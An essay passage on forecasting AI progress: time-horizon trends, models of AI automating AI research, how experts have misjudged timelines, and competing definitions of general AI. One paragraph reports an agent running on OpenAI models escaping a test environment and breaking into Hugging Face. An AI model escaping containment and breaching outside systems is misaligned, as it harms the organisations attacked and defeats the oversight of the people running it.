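Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which makes it possible to apply the AI Impacts method to today's models. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, against a previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The gain of 5 points is therefore worth

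5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36 years

or about four months. The discontinuity is smaller than that, because some of those points were due anyway in the time between the two models. An analysis by Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a score of only 166. If that is the right comparison, the gain was 8 points, or about seven months, and nowhere near ten years.

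However, years are a misleading unit for a technology that moves this fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizons METR measures are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, one year of progress multiplies the length of task a model can complete by ten, and a ten-year jump would multiply it by ten billion. The threshold AI Impacts used for ships and bridges is therefore far too high for AI, where even a one-year jump would be dramatic.

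The smooth trend is dramatic enough already. To get from one-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks, roughly a working week, a model's time horizon has to double log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 times:

5.3 × 3.6 ≈ 19 months

The last part, from a working day to a working week, takes only about eight months. A manager who tried an agent on a week-long project, watched it fail and tried again a year later might think there had been a breakthrough, even though the rate of progress had not changed. But David has only two weeks to save his project. Two weeks of this progress lengthens the time horizon by only about 9%, which would not turn a writing aid into a general AI.

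### How much the time horizon can tell

METR estimates time horizons from tasks that are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. The best model then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that figure had been doubling every seven months since 2019. The doubling has since become about twice as fast, which has steepened the trend but is not a jump above it.

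Grace's history gives some reason to watch for such changes. Fifteen of the 38 trends sharply changed speed at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by nearly 6 degrees a year afterwards.

Statisticians have questioned whether every doubling of an AI's time horizon represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon can jump without any sudden improvement in the model, because a model that could do two-minute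 tasks was already close to doing half-hour ones.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems to be known more reliably than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which at the current rate would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by about four months.

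A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figures describe what a new employee or contractor with little background knowledge could do, and that horizons for different kinds of work probably vary by several factors of ten. METR has started to include work that needs more judgement, and the models did badly at some of it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AIs designed new tests for METR, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

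Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Epoch AI also found that AI progress has recently accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses figures from the company's own researchers, reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably about three hours or a little less. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, about nine times as long, so agents' performance on real work at OpenAI seems to lag performance on METR's tasks by roughly eleven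 months at the current rate of progress.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He says that the length of task OpenAI's agents can do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend implies. The figures look better at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a higher share than they completed of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Their horizon at that standard therefore more than doubled in seven months, though at METR's rate it would have nearly quadrupled. Naam is probably right that agents are improving more slowly at real work, but they are still improving quickly, and neither set of figures shows a sudden leap.

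### AI that improves AI

AI progress could become sudden without any single large jump if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, because each improvement would bring the next one sooner. AI Impacts pointed out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but it might feel like one. The group was sceptical because feedback loops are common and very rarely run far enough to dominate everything else. It said it would take the idea more seriously if somebody modelled the loop with real data and found very fast growth.

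Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that AI can do all the work of AI researchers, and ask what would follow if nobody built any more chips. Software could still improve through better training methods, data or scaffolding.

Their model depends on one number, r, which is how many times software ability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. To double ability once more, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling also requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers are now twice as capable, and so get through the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

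2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r = 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at a steady rate. If r is larger, progress speeds up, and if it is smaller, good ideas become harder to find faster than the researchers improve. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
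|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.85 times as long | 3 weeks | 16 months |
| 1.0 | Equally long | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 3.6 years | 13 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. A moderate difference in r therefore determines whether the transformation takes little more than a year or over a decade.

With r = 1.3, each doubling is shorter than the last, and an infinite number of them would fit into about 20 months. This can't happen, so the formula must stop applying at some point. In a cautionary example from Grace's study, the size of British warships grew along a curve of this type that was heading for infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, compared with 400 years ahead of an ordinary one, but nobody then built a larger ship for about forty years.

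To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, which they measure by the number of researchers. For example, the computing power that image recognition programs needed to get the same results fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so their efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 18 months in that period, r would be 18 ÷ 15 = 1.2. From evidence in several fields, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1. They think the first AI able to do all AI research could therefore lead to far better systems within months.

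This conclusion is only as reliable as the estimates of software progress, which vary widely. If the compute needed for a given ability halves each year, efficiency doubles once a year. If it falls tenfold, efficiency doubles 3.3 times a year, and r is 3.3 times as high. Researchers defend both figures for language models, so r could plausibly be above or below 1.

### Do experiments need more chips?

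The calculation also assumes that doubling the researchers' ability doubles the research. But AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas, which takes computing power. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a thousand brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

A simple way to include this is to assume that doubling both labour and computing power doubles the research effort, while doubling either one alone multiplies it by √2 ≈ 1.41. Each doubling of software ability then takes 2^(1/r − ½) times as long as the last. For r = 1.3, that is 1.21, so progress slows down. It speeds up only if r is above 2.

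Eth and Davidson answer that better software also lets experiments run on less computing power. If each doubling of ability halves the amount an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the original formula applies again. They similarly answer the objection that training each new model takes months by arguing that more efficient training takes less time. Both answers seem partly right. But if Gundlach and colleagues are correct that the most important improvements produce gains only on ever larger machines, a company with fixed hardware would eventually stop finding them.

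ELOPe's situation is close to the one in this model while its number of servers stays fixed. In the novel, it improves partly because high-performance computing specialists come to work on its code, so people still do the research. The feedback loop could run without them only if ELOPe were already as good as they are. The loop can explain how a very capable AI quickly becomes much more capable, but not how an email program becomes capable of research.

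### Signs of the loop in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

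By the AI Impacts definition, two years of progress in one year puts Anthropic a year ahead of its old trend. It got there through faster progress across a series of models, three of them unreleased. People outside the company could not see those three, so the next release could look more abrupt to them than to Anthropic's staff.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones complained that the public version "is missing too much".

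Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Since overall progress only doubled, either they overestimated the gain or something other than their work, such as computing power for experiments, limited progress. According to the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times as it received more details. Most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

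OpenAI's figures also show that its agents still need human help. The agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson says he now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he previously thought. He also thinks Anthropic's experience refutes the strongest form of the objection about experiments, because progress roughly doubled mainly through extra labour, without a matching acceleration in computing power. But he finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will matter later, and says an intelligence explosion "could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

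All this evidence comes from companies with some of the world's largest computing budgets, whose researchers are deliberately using AI to build better AI. If progress does become explosive, it will most likely happen first at these companies, where people are measuring it, rather than in ordinary software such as an email service.

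## Have people been surprised by AI so far?

Careful measurement of how fast AI has improved doesn't guarantee that anyone will expect what comes next. Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that no event before the arrival of general AI would convince everybody that it was close. His argument is about how people respond to warning signs, so it doesn't depend on the sudden leap that he predicted in his debate with Hanson.

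### A room full of smoke

The essay starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

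If each of three students had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, whatever the others did, the chance that at least one would report it is:

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

Only three of the eight groups, or 38%, did so. Each student was therefore much less likely to act when others were present. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone tries to look calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

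Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it and nobody will think them foolish. Impressive AI results are like the smoke, but people can always argue about what they mean. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned, among other things, that chess needs less intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky expects such arguments to continue almost until general AI exists.

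He also thinks experts are bad at judging how far away general AI is. They say it is far away because they can't see how to build it with their present tools, and because their own work feels hard. But the tools improve quickly. He asked how long it took before one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole field had once managed with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years. When general AI arrives also depends on what the leading project knows, and most experts don't work there.

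At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other chose Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and doubted that AI's accuracy on them would rise from 50 or 60% to 80 or 90% in that time. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%, which did not disprove the forecast but left much less room for error.

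Survey answers can be just as unreliable, because they can change with the way a question is asked. In a survey of 352 AI researchers that Yudkowsky cites, some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked the nearly identical question of when machines could take over every occupation, and their figure was 121 years, which is 77 years later. The second group had first given dates for several particular jobs, including one they expected machines to take over especially late, and this probably pushed their final answer later.

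### Were the Wright brothers and Fermi typical?

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is about people who misjudged their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, but he did so three years later.

Both stories are true, but they leave out context. Wright made his remark after a disappointing season of glider tests, and it probably reflected a bad mood more than a considered estimate. He told the story himself in a 1908 speech to explain why he had stopped trusting his own predictions. Fermi's 90% left a 10% chance that a chain reaction would work, and a forecaster who gives ten things a 10% chance should expect one of them to happen. His colleague Leo Szilard, who had applied for a patent on the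 chain reaction in 1934, took the possibility much more seriously. Yudkowsky argues that outsiders still would have had no way to tell which expert to believe, and that seems right.

He also chose his examples because they were striking. A reply to the essay compares waiting for a breakthrough to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the correct expectation is twenty more rolls. Similarly, if an invention has a 2% chance of arriving in any year, the correct expectation is always fifty more years. The chance that it arrives within two years is:

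1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

If experts rightly say that 100 inventions are each fifty years away on average, and each has the same chance of arriving every year, about four will arrive within two years. An essayist could pick those four as examples, so such cases don't show that experts usually predict inventions too late. But the same reasoning also supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, because an invention's arrival will surprise people who have made no mistake.

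### The opposite record

AI has more often arrived later than people promised. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from 1950 onwards, which other researchers had collected for MIRI. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to make the work seem relevant but late enough to spare the forecaster embarrassment for most of a career. Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and most of those had put AI about as far ahead. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts become good at predictions when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who predict general AI don't get that feedback.

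The paper became known for another conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. That was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column they had used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the forecasters did for a living:

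| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they clearly differ. People who work on general AI expect it soonest, most likely because few would choose that career if they thought success was a century away. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that this kind of selection makes experts' predictions decades too early.

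People who publish predictions are also a selected group, so the field's famous failed predictions may partly reflect who was willing to name an exciting date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the same collection, with 65 predictions. Among the seven made by AI researchers before 2000, the median date for human-level AI was 1988. However, AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that a larger survey from the early years was not especially optimistic.

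For later predictions, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents expected AI about a decade later. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's explanation. If researchers were hiding their alarm to avoid looking foolish, like the students in the smoke, they should have given earlier dates in a fairly anonymous survey than in public. The finding doesn't rule out his explanation, because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that those who expected AI soon were willing to say so publicly.

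Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has held up better than most forecasts. Its midpoint was 2017, 24 years after he wrote, which is within the popular range. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous list of failed predictions, counts his forecast as wrong because his "within thirty years" ended in 2023, but the window has about four years left. AI can already prove theorems that defeated the best mathematicians, yet the best models are still worse than an ordinary employee at office work. Vinge's window may turn out slightly too early or about right, and it overlaps with the first years of Hertling's range, 2024 to 2050. Boys Who Cried AI also includes a forecast for 2021 that Yudkowsky made in 1996, long before he warned others about predicting dates.

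### Eighteen months of forecasts

More recently, forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

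Todd's own forecasts were more aggressive than most, and several were still far too low. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a difficult programming benchmark he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% a year before that date. Other forecasts missed in the same direction:

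| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, by superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, in the scenario *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Over 3 hours by May 2026 |
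| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, by most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Both companies' revenue figures are annual rates based on recent sales. The companies reached the predicted revenue about five months early, though the miss looks modest in dollars. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue but was more accurate overall, since events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted. Todd may have overestimated revenue, having predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

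He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. Early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new rates. He also treated every percentage point as an equal step, which can make even a regular trend come as a big surprise. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds two points every six months expects 10% after another 18 months, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 32%.

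The worst forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months later, in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The survey is the closest modern match to Wilbur Wright's fifty-year prediction, and it is better evidence because it recorded the views of many researchers at the time.

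Some recent forecasts expected too much of AI. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews predictions made between 2023 and 2025 about AI in 2025 and finds that most were overestimates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of the "loudest" public predictions, had settled only five by September 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses included forecasts that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that agents would join the workforce that year.

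These results are compatible with Todd's because they cover different people. Somebody who volunteers a bold prediction about next year probably believes that next year will be impressive. A panel also includes people who would never have made a public forecast, and its members have to answer whatever questions the organisers set. AI Impacts found the same difference between statements and surveys in older predictions. Panels are the better guide to whether people were surprised, and they underestimated the pace of progress more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

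### What the experts expect now

The same institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports answers from April and May. The survey's strict definition of general AI required a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

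The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough idea of how much an early arrival would surprise them:

0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039

General AI in 2035 would therefore surprise the typical expert without proving the forecast unreasonable.

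The panel's short-term forecasts were soon out of date. When the survey opened on April 20, AI could complete 90-minute software tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Almost eight months' worth of expected progress appeared in under three weeks, although the model had been in development since long before the survey opened.

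Forecasters who follow the subject full-time changed their minds almost as quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why, over three months, two of them brought forward their forecasts of when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because one new model had impressed him and partly because METR's trend was steeper than he had thought.

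A typical expert who says 2050 and a specialist who expects AI to replace software engineers in 2028 are predicting different milestones, but they clearly interpret the same evidence very differently, as Yudkowsky predicted. He even listed AI that seems intelligent in conversation as something leading researchers would accept as a sign. ChatGPT met that description in 2022, but they continued to disagree.

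### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

Mathematicians were unusually well placed to see AI's mathematical ability emerge, because they can judge for themselves how hard a problem is. In February 2026, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer's opinion that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

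In July, mathematicians were still divided over whether AI would surpass them. A reporter interviewed more than 20 of them at their main international congress for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many expected AI to keep complementing human talent. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected it to become "robustly superhuman" at professional mathematics very soon, and felt strongly enough about this to join OpenAI's safety team. The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September, several hundred more results in October and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

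*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8 about their reactions to AI. Of these, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Only 9% said they had become more likely to stay, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. The three MIT researchers who ran the survey write that AI had improved at proving theorems faster than "most of us were prepared for".

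They call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through department mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. It also had no question about what people had expected a year earlier. But someone who had fully expected the summer's results would have had little reason to revise a career plan because of them, so a fall for seven people in ten is fairly good evidence of surprise. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on October 6, so the figure can't reflect the largest shock.

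People also become less surprised by AI over time. One respondent described a visitor who took an unpublished problem from a laboratory's presentation, gave it to an AI and sent back a proof. The respondent wrote that the visitor's behaviour was unnerving, but that AI's ability to solve the problem was no surprise. After the October release, The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* reported that doctoral students in India had become anxious about discussing unfinished work, in case somebody used AI to finish it first. Students also used the release to learn about open problems in areas that were beginning to interest them.

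The mathematicians' response weakens one part of Yudkowsky's argument. They changed their plans without waiting for their profession to agree, so people can act on warning signs before there is general agreement. But most of them acted only after AI had the relevant ability, and a general AI might leave less time to adjust after it arrives.

### A wrong date or the wrong thing

So far, nearly all these errors have been about dates. Forecasters can also be surprised in a different way, by being wrong about what kind of thing arrives.

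Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was wrong almost only about the date. In 2020 she estimated how much compute it would take to train a general AI, partly by comparison with the brain, and when developers would have that much. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with seeing that larger computers would drive progress, but judges her date about twenty years too late. Because she had identified the right cause, she could correct the date as new figures came in, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Someone who makes this kind of error may run out of time to prepare, but will be watching the right companies and preparing for roughly the right thing.

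A mistake about what kind of method will work is harder to correct. An extract in Fortune (2026) from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* describes the old assumption that programmers would have to build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine by hand. Language models learned this connection by predicting text. Someone waiting for a good enough hand-made dictionary of meanings would have seen little progress towards it in 2022, and might have concluded that capable language software was still far away.

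Such errors can also make AI look closer or more disruptive than it is. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and did nothing but read scans. Hinton called his forecast "way early", but more time alone would not have fixed it. About a hundred approved AI systems now interpret scans, so he was largely right that AI would be able to read them, but wrong that it would replace radiologists. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania draws a similar distinction for AI in general. He thinks people who expected rapid improvement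 were clearly right, while those who expected AI to transform the world have yet to see it happen.

In Hertling's story, Avogadro's staff don't watch ELOPe because it never occurs to them that an email feature could become a general AI. They are wrong about what kind of software could become one. By contrast, a company that expects general AI in 2050 and gets it in 2030 from a leading laboratory is wrong about the date, and its staff could have followed the laboratory's progress in the news. The studies of past predictions can't show how common mistakes like the Avogadro staff's are, because Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year and the recent panels forecast scores on existing benchmarks. The studies are good evidence that a general AI could come earlier than most people expect, but they provide very little evidence about whether it could come from software that nobody is watching.

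The limited evidence suggests that the people building AI are harder to surprise than everyone else. The leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly sooner than it came, whereas David expected his directive only to get him servers. But company leaders have a commercial reason to promise a lot, so some may have been nearly right by luck.

The builders' advantage may depend on progress continuing along its present path. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is steady work that a project manager can schedule, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, though they noted that mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove. If general AI still needs a new idea, nobody even knows what that idea is about. If Byrnes is right that the missing method will look useless until it is nearly finished, nobody could see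 it coming from benchmark scores or revenue, and the experts who now follow language models closely would be watching the wrong technology.

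## Would anyone notice when a general AI arrived?

Someone watching the right technology could still miss when it becomes general. People might disagree about whether a system counts as a general AI. The general ability might belong to a group of programs that nobody tests together. Or the system might work inside one company for months before outsiders hear of it.

### Claims that it is already here

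In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought general AI had arrived. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra, the model OpenAI launched that day, met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling general AI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring that general AI had arrived, Brockman described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

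Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made the claim much earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), they argued that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of general AI. Those models could discuss any topic, do many kinds of tasks, work in dozens of languages, handle images as well as text, and follow instructions for jobs their designers had never imagined. The two computer scientists compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do almost any calculation.

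The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. His *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) compared the claim to a 1960s belief that researchers could solve computer vision in a summer. He has long argued that a robust AI also needs machinery for manipulating symbols by rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that if a system passes a well-made test, it doesn't matter how it works inside. This seems the right standard for an accidental AI, because ELOPe's victims would lose their email accounts whether or not it manipulated symbols.

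More people have since accepted the claim that general AI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a *Nature* commentary in which four researchers, two of them philosophers, conclude that it does by reasonable standards. In January 2026 Willison quoted the novelist Robin Sloan, who agreed that it had arrived but thought "we'll never know" exactly when.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and said "We are now, like, in the singularity." An agent running on OpenAI models had just escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a reply from the analyst Brian Jackson, who pointed out that the models were still trying to finish a task that people had given them, and that OpenAI could shut them down.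 By Jackson's standard, an AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. A system could be general without meeting that standard.

### One model, several verdicts

Whether anyone would notice depends heavily on the definition of general AI, as GPT-6 Astra shows. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize's test puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the aim. Astra scored 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer moves than the median person tested. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, its best score was 62.7%.

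ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve them with the standard software.

OpenAI's Charter sets a different test, defining general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with many steps. Those scores don't include a comparison with people. Hong's trial at Epoch AI's office set a human standard, and Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of it.

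Another definition, proposed by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) in *A Definition of AGI*, requires a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Like an intelligence test, it scores the machine on ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and models were especially poor at storing long-term memories. A model with full marks for everything else and none for this would score 90%, but might still be hopeless at a job that required it to remember what happened last week.

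| Definition of general AI | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Competent at nearly any information task that people can put into words and score (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Passes |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Matches people in unfamiliar games if it keeps its reasoning, but not with the standard software |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Uncertain; the older GPT-5 scored 57% |
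| Works autonomously and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Probably fails |

More evidence about Astra would settle some of these entries, but it wouldn't settle which row to use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes this argument in detail. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check, under several kinds of definition, the claim that current AI is general because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. Under economic definitions, the claim couldn't be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. A phrase like "better than the average human" also leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions.

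Google DeepMind has tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. Its *Levels of AGI* (2023) rated systems by how well and how broadly they perform. According to Aguilera Briones, it placed the language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging", and no public system had reached the later level, "Competent". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, instead lists the aspects of human cognition that a general AI should match. A scale makes progress easier to follow, but someone still has to decide which level should prompt a warning.

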